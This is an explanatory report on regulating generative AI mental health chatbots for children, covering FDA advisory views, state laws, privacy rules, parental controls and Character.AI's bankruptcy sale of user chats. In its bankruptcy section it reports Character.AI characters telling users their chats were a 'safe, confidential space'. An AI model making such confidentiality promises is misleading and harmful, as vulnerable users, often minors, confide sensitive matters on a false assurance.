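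Supervision takes far more work. If a pediatrician had 50 patients who each sent 260 messages, the average for Therabot's users, she would need 36 hours to read all 13,000 at ten seconds each, not counting the chatbot's replies. Few practices could spare that much time. A commercial service would probably have its clinicians read only what software flagged as a possible crisis, so they would miss any crisis the software failed to recognize.

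### The FDA's advisory committee

On November 6, 2025, the same month as the parents' survey, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice isn't binding, about generative AI devices for mental health. The chair, the cardiologist Ami Bhatt, limited the discussion to products intended to diagnose or treat a condition, which excluded ChatGPT and similar tools. The FDA had not authorized any such product that used generative AI, so the committee discussed the hypothetical ones described in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

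The first was a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not seeing a therapist. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, describes the FDA's example patient as someone with bouts of tearfulness who didn't want a therapist but was willing to try software at home. Committee members thought such a product could widen access, shorten waits and help clinicians notice sooner when a patient needed more care. They also worried about missed signs of self-harm, unsafe advice, overuse, and performance that worsens as the model changes.

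Their conditions were demanding even for adults. They wanted trials that excluded few patients and compared the software with something stronger than a waiting list. The trials should measure symptoms, daily functioning and how often the software misses a danger, and testing should begin under clinician oversight. The Therabot trial would meet some of these conditions, but its comparison was a waiting list.

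Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist on the committee, wanted regular reports on how a patient was doing with the chatbot because "I'm the one who wrote the prescription". He compared this to prescribing a drug. A prescription could reassure parents more than a recommendation does, because it makes a particular doctor feel responsible for the result.

The FDA then asked about selling the chatbot over the counter. For adults who already had a diagnosis, committee members would consider it only for mild depression, and only with evidence as strong as for supervised use. They thought a chatbot that diagnosed and treated depression by itself would be much riskier, and one that did so for several mood disorders would be the riskiest. Craven reports that Ray Dorsey, another member, wanted years of safety data from thousands of people before any over-the-counter sale.

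Finally, the FDA asked what would change if the patients were 21 or younger. Bhatt told the agency that the committee was "so concerned that we don't know what to say". Members agreed that the risk would be substantially greater than for adults, citing developing brains, large differences in maturity, complicated relations between children and caregivers, and the known harms of too much screen time. But they recognized that many young people can't get care, which Bhatt called incredibly unfair.

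The committee didn't rule out a prescription chatbot for young people. FDA records these conditions:

- large, well-controlled trials in young patients, with child mental health specialists involved
- a design suited to the child's stage of development
- strict limits on use
- continuous clinician oversight, with data going back to the clinician
- a clear route to human help, and protection of privacy and safety at each age

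Jessica Jackson, a committee member from the nonprofit Mental Health America, suggested that the app switch itself off after a set time. A company could add that feature quickly, but the trials needed to meet the committee's conditions would take years. Developers are far from meeting those conditions, given the lack of completed trials of generative chatbots in young children.

The committee expressed "strong discomfort" with any future over-the-counter or autonomous use by young people. Most parents in the Harvard survey expressed a similar view, if they were picturing software treating a child alone. Parents who would accept a chatbot only under a psychologist's supervision would also be close to the committee's view.

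### What the FDA has done since

After the August 2026 discussion paper, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department confirmed to the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA still hadn't authorized a generative AI device for any medical purpose. So pediatricians have no FDA-authorized generative chatbot to prescribe.

She could prescribe other kinds of software, which the FDA continues to authorize. In October 2026 the agency cleared Motivista, a prescription smartphone app for symptoms of schizophrenia. Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*, reports that the app is for patients aged 18 and over and is used alongside clinician-managed outpatient care. Its maker supported the application with a phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing. The clearance shows that mental health software, at least for adults, can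 pass review if its maker has the evidence.

The FDA has also let some unauthorized products reach patients through its TEMPO pilot program. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that the agency may choose not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, while a company collects data on how its device performs in ordinary care. The device must accompany clinician-supervised treatment and must not pose a potential for serious risk. The FDA expects companies to apply for authorization eventually.

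One of the first four participants, Limbic, offers something close to AI-led therapy. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes scheduled 20-minute phone calls in which an AI voice delivers CBT, with clinician oversight. The patients are on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people 65 and over. Another participant, SonderMind, is making an app for adults 22 and older to use alongside therapy or medication, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. MedTech Dive adds that the app is not for people who are suicidal, manic or psychotic, or who have post-traumatic stress disorder.

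The pilot should produce useful evidence about supervised AI therapy, but mostly from older adults, whereas the Harvard survey concerned children. It could still help children indirectly, for instance by showing how often the supervising clinicians have to intervene.

The agency's main policy statement since the committee met is its discussion paper of August 2026. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. One proposal is to rank generative devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A program that summarizes a visit for a doctor to check would rank low on independence, while a chatbot that treats a suicidal teenager without a clinician would rank near the top on both. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled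 Medical Devices* (2026) notes that products for patients may need stronger controls than products for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognize a mistake. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to children.

No one can test every possible conversation, so the paper suggests assessing such a device somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with exams, supervision and public reporting. It also proposes letting companies such as OpenAI file confidential information about their models with the FDA. That would help with products like the depression chatbot built on GPT-4o, whose developers don't control the underlying model.

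MedTech Dive reports that in the same paper, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterward. This could bring useful products to patients sooner, and monitoring can find faults that appear only when many people use a product. But parents have more reason to be wary of this idea, because the first users would bear more of the risk. The advisory committee wanted strong evidence before products for children go on sale.

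The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* also lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments, which MedTech Dive found was still marked "under construction" after the August paper. That guidance would probably help pediatricians more than the broader paper, since it should clarify what counts as adequate proof.

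### What the professional bodies advise

The main professional bodies have mostly asked for stricter rules and have not endorsed particular chatbots. They differ mainly in what they want regulators to fix first.

The American Psychological Association is fairly hopeful about prescription software. Craven (2025), in *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices*, reports that Vaile Wright asked for a public list of the products the FDA has cleared and those it has chosen not to regulate actively. A pediatrician with ten minutes per patient could use such a list but could hardly investigate each app herself.

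The American Psychiatric Association was more skeptical. Its representative, Brooke Trainum, told the committee that there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. This is a strict standard, because the randomized Therabot trial had already appeared. Trainum wanted larger samples and better controls. The association asked for standard labels stating each tool's uses, limits and validation studies. It also wanted clinical oversight of high-risk tools and a bar on public access to any that are too risky.

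In April 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) wrote to the leaders of three congressional groups concerned with AI and digital health. According to Medical Economics, the AMA wanted chatbots to disclose that they are machines and to detect crises. It also wanted limits on advertising and FDA review of any chatbot that diagnoses or treats a mental health condition. *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*, a summary of a news report, explains that the AMA wants a product's legal status to depend on what it does rather than what its maker says it is for.

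The AMA's test would fit the way children use chatbots better than the current test does, because a teenager who gets six weeks of CBT exercises from a "wellness companion" is receiving something like treatment, whatever the maker calls it. The AMA's test would be harder to apply to ChatGPT, because regulators would have to decide how much therapeutic conversation makes a general-purpose product a medical device.

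In *Counseling Patients and Families on Using AI Chatbots*, updated in June 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics calls it unrealistic and probably unhelpful to tell families, including those with children under 15, to avoid chatbots entirely. It suggests that pediatricians ask about AI use as routinely as they ask about sleep, and that parents ask their teenagers to show them how they use AI. Worrying signs include poor sleep, withdrawal from other people and talk of an AI friend.

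A pediatrician who follows this advice will discuss chatbots with many families but won't recommend one as treatment. The AAP cites an evaluation in which experts rated generative therapy chatbots that young people use as very accessible but poor at therapeutic methods and assessing risk. It sees some benefits for young adolescents, such as a chance to practice a difficult conversation.

In the same month, the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP) adopted its *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026), which is mostly about AI inside clinics. It asks doctors to tell families when they use AI in a child's care, and asks regulators to make sure that automated systems don't override clinical judgment or withhold care. A note in the statement discloses that AI helped write it. AACAP's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a fact sheet for parents published a month later, is much blunter,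 stating that AI companions are not safe tools for children.

### The developers' replies

Developers disagree about how much oversight their products need. Jacobson, speaking for the Therabot team, urged the FDA not to make chatbots prescription-only or tie each one to a single diagnosis. He argued that patients often have several conditions, that models change quickly, and that huge numbers of people already use unregulated chatbots.

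His objection to single-diagnosis rules is persuasive. Many depressed teenagers are also anxious, and it would be odd if a chatbot authorized for depression had to stop helping when a girl said she was afraid to go to school. But the company would still need evidence that the chatbot can help with anxiety, where the results of chatbot trials have been weakest.

The argument against requiring a prescription is strongest for adults. If an adult can open ChatGPT immediately but needs an appointment to get a tested therapy chatbot, the rule may push people toward the less suitable product. But a child with suspected depression needs an evaluation anyway, and the pediatrician who does it could write the prescription. That would take most families little extra time, although it would exclude families who can't get to a doctor and teenagers who don't want their parents to know.

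Jacobson proposed several safeguards: training data reviewed by experts, several layers of safety checks, routes to crisis help, human oversight and monitoring after release. Developers would test their own models continually, and the FDA would audit how they did it. This seems more practical than asking the agency to retest every update. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research nonprofit, doubted that an understaffed FDA could keep up with products that change constantly. MIT researchers suggested also requiring companies to give independent researchers access to test the models, which would be a useful addition to Jacobson's plan.

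Slingshot AI makes Ash, a generative app for stress and relationship problems. Slingshot's representative, the psychologist Thomas Hull, argued that such wellness products can be low-risk under existing rules and don't need heavy new ones. He said the company repeatedly tells users that Ash can't diagnose them and that they must pair it with professional care. Zuckerman objected that wellness and treatment overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. This objection seems right for teenagers, who may not know how serious their problem is when they download the app.

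Chase Chick, who runs Gray Sky AI, favored more oversight than Hull did. In his company's app, a licensed counselor steps in when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. A committee member asked how regulators could stop companies from meeting an oversight requirement with too few staff, and Chick replied that the rules should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. Without such a rule, a company could claim to have clinician oversight with one counselor for 100,000 teenagers.

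Doctors and developers also have to settle who is liable when something goes wrong. Jacobson told the committee that developers should bear most of the responsibility when their tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, said that the organizations that deploy AI usually bear the liability now, because technology companies have nothing like malpractice insurance. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that medical groups asked the FDA in October 2026 to hold technology companies responsible for the safety of generative AI devices.

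The medical groups have an obvious interest in that answer, but they are right that pediatricians can't inspect a language model. Pediatricians can reasonably be held responsible for choosing suitable patients and following up. If the law also made them liable for the software's mistakes, few would recommend even a good chatbot.

### State laws on AI therapy

States have acted faster than the FDA. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois and Nevada, which passed laws in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, which followed in 2026. But "ban" can mean forbidding the product, the way a company advertises it, or a therapist's use of it. Tennessee's law reportedly only bars presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. A company there could presumably still offer a chatbot that discusses depression, as long as it didn't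 call the chatbot a therapist.

Illinois's law is much broader. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and some other support, but not to make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

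This means that Illinois therapists may not let a chatbot treat a patient while they watch, the arrangement that the FDA's advisers were most willing to consider. The act has no exception for products that the FDA authorizes, so such a chatbot might remain unlawful there even if the FDA authorized it.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 prohibits companies from offering AI they have specifically programmed to do the work of a mental health professional, and from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Therapists may use AI for administrative tasks but not to treat patients directly. The law is unusually relevant to children because it also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of school counselors, psychologists and social workers. The rules for companies cover only specific programming and claims, so they probably don't apply to a teenager's ordinary conversation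 with ChatGPT about a bad day.

Utah allows mental health chatbots under conditions set by House Bill 452, also from 2025. The law covers generative chatbots that a company presents as able to provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or that a reasonable person would believe can do so. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the user starts, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. The law also restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. A company gains some legal protection against a charge of unlicensed practice if it files a written safety policy with the state and follows it. The policy must cover, among other things, regular testing and the involvement of licensed therapists in developing the chatbot.

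California and New York have regulated companion chatbots instead. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and, at least every three hours, tell the user to take a break and remind them that the chatbot isn't human. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and applies to users of all ages. It requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer the user to crisis services, and remind them every three hours that they are not talking to a person.

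| State | Product covered | Main approach | Penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | AI offered as therapy | Only a licensed professional may conduct therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | AI programmed or promoted as mental health care | Companies may not offer it | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots | Allowed, with disclosure and limits on data and advertising | Up to $2,500 per violation |
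| California | Companion chatbots | Crisis procedure and extra protection for minors | At least $1,000 per violation, through private lawsuits |
| New York | Companion chatbots | Crisis detection and regular reminders | Up to $15,000 per day |

The crisis rules are probably more valuable than the reminders. A 14-year-old who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would never reach the three-hour mark, and many children know that the character is software but become attached to it anyway. Thomas Maddox, a member of the FDA committee, made a similar objection to reminders in therapy chatbots. He thought regulators might have to limit what the software can do.

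Bans can remove the products most openly designed as therapy while leaving general-purpose chatbots, which teenagers mostly use, available. Illinois's ban may protect some families from untested treatment but leave others with ChatGPT as the easiest substitute. That depends on what young people do when a therapy app disappears, which a comparison of neighboring states could help show.

Federal law could override some of these rules. In March 2026, the White House proposed a framework for Congress to preempt most state regulation of AI. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) explains that states could still enforce their generally applicable laws protecting children. Laws like those in Illinois and Nevada cover patients of every age, so it isn't clear that they would qualify for this exception.

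### A pediatrician in Illinois and one in Utah

Suppose a pediatrician has diagnosed mild depression in a 14-year-old boy who has no suicidal thoughts. The wait for a therapist is four months. His parents have seen an app with a generative chatbot advertised as "therapy for teens", and they ask the pediatrician whether he should try it.

In Illinois, the company would very likely break the law by offering the app to the family as therapy, because no licensed professional conducts the sessions. The pediatrician's position is less clear. The act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so its detailed limits on therapists' use of AI don't obviously apply to her, and mentioning another company's app isn't clearly the same as offering therapy. Her clinic would come much closer to a violation if it gave the boy an account and described it as his treatment. The sensible course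 is to discuss the app honestly but not suggest it, since its maker probably can't lawfully provide it there. She could still suggest a mood diary or a self-help program that doesn't claim to be therapy.

In Utah, the clinician may suggest a chatbot, and state law puts most of the duties on the company. But if the company claims that its app treats depression, federal law generally still requires FDA authorization, which no generative chatbot has, and the mental health products in the TEMPO pilot aren't for 14-year-olds. A wellness app that makes no such claim would be legally safer to suggest, and she should tell the parents plainly that it is not a treatment for their son's depression.

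Her suggestion in Utah would be a recommendation, not a prescription, and would come with no supervision unless she arranged it. It could be reasonably responsible if she chose a particular app, explained that its maker hasn't tested it on boys like him, kept his place on the waiting list and saw him again in two weeks. She should also tell the parents whom to call if he gets worse, and not assume that the app will detect it. If he had severe depression or suicidal thoughts, she should not suggest the app in either state as something to use while he waits, and should arrange urgent care from a person.

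## Confidentiality, and what parents know of their children's use

Parents in the Harvard survey also wanted a guarantee of confidentiality and privacy. It matters whose access that guarantee would limit. Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells a chatbot that she has been making herself vomit after meals. The company that runs the chatbot could use her words to train its models or choose advertisements. A hacker, a court or a business that buys the company could obtain them. Her parents could also read them, which may be what she fears most.

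A chatbot can protect her better against some of these than others. For example, one that ran entirely on her phone would keep her words from the company and most outsiders, but her mother could still pick up the phone and read them.

### What the privacy laws cover

The main federal law on medical privacy, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to certain organizations, not to all health information. It covers health insurers, most doctors, clinics and hospitals, and the contractors that handle patients' information for them. These organizations may use the information for treatment, payment and their own operations, but need written permission for most other purposes, including selling it.

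HIPAA doesn't normally cover what the girl types into an ordinary ChatGPT account, because OpenAI is not her doctor or insurer. If she tells her pediatrician the same thing, HIPAA covers the note in her file. It would also cover what she typed into a chatbot that the clinic provided through a contractor as part of her care, even if the chatbot ran on the same model as ChatGPT. Parents offered such a chatbot can ask whether the contractor has signed a HIPAA agreement with the clinic.

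The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers commercial websites and apps that are aimed at children under 13, or whose operators know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. The operator must get a parent's consent before collecting a child's information, and must let the parent see it and have it deleted. COPPA protects young children from companies by giving their parents control, but it gives the children no privacy from their parents.

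COPPA protects only children under 13, so it covers only some of the children in the Harvard survey, who were 5 to 17. OpenAI's terms set 13 as the minimum age for ChatGPT. An 11-year-old who enters a false birth date may get no protection from COPPA, because the company may not know how old she is.

A 15-year-old using ChatGPT is therefore protected mainly by state privacy laws and the company's own policy. Regulators can charge a company with deceiving consumers if it breaks its policy, but the company can usually change the policy.

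A therapist's duty of confidentiality is much stronger, and it comes from state law and professional ethics as well as HIPAA. A therapist who gossips about a patient can lose her license, and courts usually can't make her testify about what the patient told her. She may break confidentiality only in limited circumstances, mainly when someone is in serious danger or she suspects child abuse. A general-purpose chatbot isn't licensed, and its maker hasn't agreed to treat anyone, so chats with it usually aren't covered by this duty or protected from disclosure in court.

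Teenagers may wrongly assume that their chats are confidential, because a chatbot can write as if it were a therapist. Colorado has tried to correct this impression in a law that also restricts AI therapy. Since June 2026, therapists and developers there may not misleadingly imply that professional confidentiality standards such as HIPAA protect conversations with AI (Sullivan, 2026, *Behavioral Health Law Ledger*). The rule doesn't make chats more private, though it may make some users more careful.

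### How many young people tell someone

Parents can't weigh these risks if they don't know their child uses a chatbot. The best evidence on whether they know is RAND's November 2025 survey of people aged 12 to 21, whose median age was 17.

The share who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot rose from 13.1 to 19.2 percent in a year, an increase of about 47 percent. In August, Powell gave the increase as 60 percent, probably calculated from rounded shares. Hao Yu, one of the researchers, mentioned those shares in an interview as one in eight and almost one in five. If the earlier sample was about the same size, the simple margin of error on the 6.1-point rise is about 3 points. Use almost certainly grew, but exactly how fast is uncertain.

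*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 42.8 percent of those who sought mental health advice from chatbots did so at least monthly. After adjustment for other characteristics, females had about twice the odds of males of seeking it, and 18- to 21-year-olds had about 3.7 times the odds of 12- to 14-year-olds.

Among young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3 percent had told nobody. That would be about 5.2 million young people, based on RAND's national estimate of 8.2 million users. The sample had only about 190 users, so the simple margin of error is about 7 points, but it is still fairly safe to conclude that most users tell nobody.

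It is harder to estimate how many parents don't know. The figure includes 18- to 21-year-olds, many of whom live away from home and have little reason to tell a parent, so younger teenagers might be more open. But some of the 37 percent who had told someone may have told only a friend. Those who told no one weren't necessarily hiding it, since a boy who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam may think it no more worth mentioning than a web search.

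Young people who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health were more likely to use chatbots for advice. Since most users had told nobody, many physicians probably don't know that some of their patients also consult a chatbot. RAND's Jonathan Cantor argues that adults should raise the subject themselves. This seems right, because a teenager who doesn't think to mention it may still answer a direct question.

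Parents are also unaware of a good deal of ordinary chatbot use. In Pew's survey from the same autumn, 64 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds said they used chatbots, while 51 percent of parents said their teen did. Pew surveyed teenagers and parents from the same households, so at least one in five teenage users (13 of every 64) had a parent who didn't report the use. The share is higher if some parents said yes when their teen said no.

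Most of these parents may be unsure whether their teen uses chatbots, rather than wrong about it. Only 18 percent of parents said that their teen didn't use them, while about three in ten weren't sure. McClain and colleagues also found that roughly four in ten parents had never talked with their teen about chatbots. In households earning under $30,000 a year, 43 percent of parents had done so, compared with 56 percent in higher-income households. Lower-income parents are also the most accepting of emotional support from chatbots, so some of the families most open to this use may be among the least likely to discuss it.

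Some teenagers have a good reason not to tell their parents that they use a chatbot for emotional support. Most of the parents Pew surveyed objected to such use, so a teenager who expects her parents to disapprove is probably right.

### Parents who want to read the chats

Many parents want the law to let them see their children's conversations with chatbots. The National Parents Union (2026), an advocacy group, published a poll on what the law should require of generative AI chatbots. The respondents were 1,527 parents of public school students, who answered in late May and early June 2026.

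| Proposed requirement for minors | Should be required | Should not | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert parents to talk of harmful or illegal behavior | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Warn the minor before showing sensitive content | 89% | 5% | 6% |
| Let parents limit the topics | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| Let parents see the conversations | 83% | 8% | 9% |
| Require a parent's permission before use | 81% | 10% | 8% |

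Parents can consistently want both confidentiality and access to the chats. A father can want the company to keep his son's chats from advertisers and still want to read them himself. In the same poll, 87 percent wanted schools to tell parents if the school will share a child's information or assignments with AI, so they evidently care about where the data goes as well as what their children write.

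The harder conflict is between the parent and the child. If the girl who makes herself vomit knows that her mother can read the whole conversation, she may leave out the vomiting or open a second account, and her mother will read a reassuring transcript. But if her mother can see nothing and the chatbot handles the subject badly, nobody who could help her will find out.

The 83 percent figure is weak evidence about how parents would settle this. The question covered minors of every age, so parents of six-year-olds and parents of 17-year-olds answered the same question, and it didn't mention that children might confide less if they knew their parents had access. All five proposals won similar support, which suggests that some parents simply favored protecting children. Parents may also want access as a precaution, without planning to read the chats every week.

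How much parents can see should probably depend largely on the child's age. Parents of a six-year-old have good reason to see the whole conversation, since a child that young can't judge the replies and will seldom expect privacy. By 16, the loss of candor that comes with parents reading the conversation is a serious drawback.

### How therapists divide the information

Therapists have the same problem with teenage patients, and they usually deal with it by agreeing on the limits of confidentiality in advance. At the start of treatment, the therapist tells the family that she will inform the parents of any serious danger and the general progress of treatment, but will keep the details private. The teenager then knows, before saying anything, what could reach the parents. If the therapist does have to tell them something, she can warn the teenager first and help with the conversation.

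Parents have more legal power than this practice suggests. They usually have to consent to a child's treatment, and HIPAA generally lets them see the child's records, though not the separate notes that some therapists keep about what patients say in sessions. Exceptions include cases where the parent has agreed to confidentiality or where state law allows the minor to consent to treatment alone.

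Many states allow minors to consent to some counseling, but the ages and conditions vary widely. In Illinois, a 12-year-old can have up to eight sessions before a parent has to agree. Parents of a 12- to 17-year-old there can ask for a summary of the diagnosis, the child's current condition and the treatment needed. But the child can object to their reading the full record, and the therapist can refuse access if there are compelling reasons. The parents can then ask a court for access.

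Supporters of such laws argue that some teenagers won't seek help if they must first ask a parent, and the argument is strongest for a boy whose father hits him. Opponents reply that parents know the child's history and look after the child between sessions. Each argument is sound for some families, which may be why Illinois leaves part of the decision to the therapist.

These laws concern professional care, so they don't clearly give a 15-year-old a right to private conversations with ChatGPT, or her parents a right to read them. A company could still copy the therapist's approach by having its chatbot tell the girl at the start what her parents might learn, alert them only to serious danger, and keep the rest private. The therapist's judgment would be harder to copy, because a therapist can learn about the family before calling the parents, while software might alert a parent who is hurting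 the child.

### What parental controls and alerts do

OpenAI's parental controls broadly resemble the therapist's approach. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's, block use at certain hours, change some settings, and receive notifications in a few high-risk situations. The original controls did not let parents read the conversations.

OpenAI has since widened the notifications. In *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, Moon (2026) reported in July that OpenAI would tell parents with linked accounts if it banned their teen for breaking its rules on violence. In August the company added alerts about eating disorders, which would matter a great deal to the parents of the girl in the example. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically gives the teen version to users who state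 an age from 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. But the alerts go only to parents who have linked an account, and parents who don't know that their teen uses ChatGPT won't have linked one.

In the outside test described earlier, the Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts for new accounts with a linked parent, even when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, but did receive them for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. It infers that alerts depend on a built-up history rather than on how serious a message is.

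Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. One troubled conversation can contain many prompts, so two alerts in 450 prompts doesn't mean the system missed 448 emergencies. The lack of alerts on new accounts is more worrying.

There may be a reason to wait for evidence from several conversations before alerting parents. Suppose software wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations and a teenager has one conversation a day. Her parents would get three or four false alarms a year. They might start to ignore the alarms, or they might confront her over an essay on a poet's suicide. Waiting for more evidence would reduce the false alarms, but it could also miss a girl who mentions suicide only once. A therapist can ask her what she meant before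 deciding whether to call anyone.

Teenagers can also avoid the controls by registering as adults. The institute did this with some test accounts, and over many days ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

Parents can adopt the therapist's approach without any software. They could agree with a 15-year-old that they won't read her chats unless they become seriously worried, and that she will tell them if she feels unsafe. This works only if she trusts her parents to keep the agreement, but the same is true of any arrangement she could evade by opening a second account.

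### Character.AI's user data in bankruptcy

The bankruptcy of Character.AI is a useful test of whether chats stay confidential from outsiders. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the assets included private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

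Some of this material resembles a therapist's files. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) describes chats in which users discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters. Character.AI stored these chats with users' profiles, internet addresses and, for users it had flagged, risk scores. A clinic that held such records would have to follow HIPAA.

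Character.AI users had reason to think their chats were private. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports on a Justice Department court filing that quotes the chatbot calling itself a "safe, confidential space" and promising to share nothing without permission. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a therapist character making a similar promise to testers from consumer groups. A language model produces such promises because a therapist would plausibly make them, whatever the company does with the chats.

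In its written policy, Character.AI stated that it did not sell personal information for money, but it reserved the right to transfer users' information if the company was sold. It updated the policy on July 1, while it was looking for a buyer.

The proposed terms of sale gave users little protection. On November 16, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs signed a contract to buy the Character.AI platform for $10 million. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal required a court order allowing the transfer of users' chats without asking for permission again. Character.AI's privacy assurances would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer gave none for the period afterward.

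Forty-two attorneys general objected. Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) warned that the buyer would have no obligation to delete people's data on request. Before the contract became public, a privacy analyst told Smalley that the old policy would bind a new owner until users agreed to a change, but the attorneys general read the proposed terms as imposing no such limit.

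The genetic testing company 23andMe, which went bankrupt in 2025, had a clearer privacy policy. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that every version since 2007 had warned customers that a sale of the company could include their data, and had said that the same privacy terms would apply to the buyer. Few customers read such warnings, but terms that bind the buyer are useful even to customers who don't read them.

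Bankruptcy law also requires the court to appoint an independent consumer privacy ombudsman if a company plans to sell personal data in breach of its privacy policy. The court appointed one for Character.AI, and the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) credits the appointment to the state's attorney general. The ombudsman advises the court and can recommend limits, but the judge decides whether to impose them.

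The terms improved for children after the auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2, 2026), the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million and would not receive under-18 users' accounts or data. Adults' information will move with the platform so they can keep their characters and chat histories. The company denies that it is selling the data to a data buyer. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

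The exclusion is valuable, but it will probably miss some children. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. That gave teenagers a strong reason to register as adults, and the chats of a 15-year-old who did so could move with the adults' data. The same could happen to the chats of someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18.

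Leaving the children's data out of the sale also doesn't delete it, and someone will have to decide what happens to it when the old company closes. The buyer will get the AI models too. If Character.AI trained them on children's chats, excluding the data won't remove what the models learned from it. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models.

A bankrupt clinic may also pass its patients' records to a new owner, but that owner would normally be another health care provider with the same duty of confidentiality. Character.AI's users have no such assurance unless the judge writes one into the order. They can still delete their accounts, and the company expects to close the sale around December 31. Parents who suspect their teenager registered as an adult could ask about it before then.

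## The therapist shortage as an argument for chatbots

A parent who dislikes chatbots and doubts that one would keep a child's secrets may still accept one if the alternative is waiting months for a therapist. Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School has argued that AI may help fill the gap left by a shortage of clinicians if its advice is sound. The strength of this argument depends on how large the shortage is and what help, if any, children without a clinician would otherwise get.

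### How many children go without care

Alyssa Burnett and colleagues analyzed Census Bureau survey data from 2023 and 2024 on 173,174 American households with children. HealthDay (2026) reports that 19.6 percent of the households had a child who needed mental health treatment, and that in 24.8 percent of those, at least one child didn't get the treatment a parent thought necessary. That works out to about 49 in every 1,000 households.

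Only 21.8 percent of households with an unmet need gave difficulty getting treatment as a reason, or about 11 in every 1,000 households. But many families who get care also struggle to find it. If the other 147 households in 1,000 with a child in need all got treatment, the 16.6 percent of them that reported difficulty would add another 24 households per 1,000.

According to SAMHSA, 57.7 percent of adolescents with a major depressive episode in 2025 received treatment, leaving about 1.6 million untreated. Yet 7.0 million Americans aged 12 to 17, more than a quarter of the age group, received some mental health treatment that year. Penn State's *Kids received mental health treatment in record numbers after pandemic* describes a study of 13 million health records in which first courses of psychotherapy rose by 26 percent from before the pandemic to the end of 2022. The supply of care has therefore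 grown, and demand has probably grown at least as fast.

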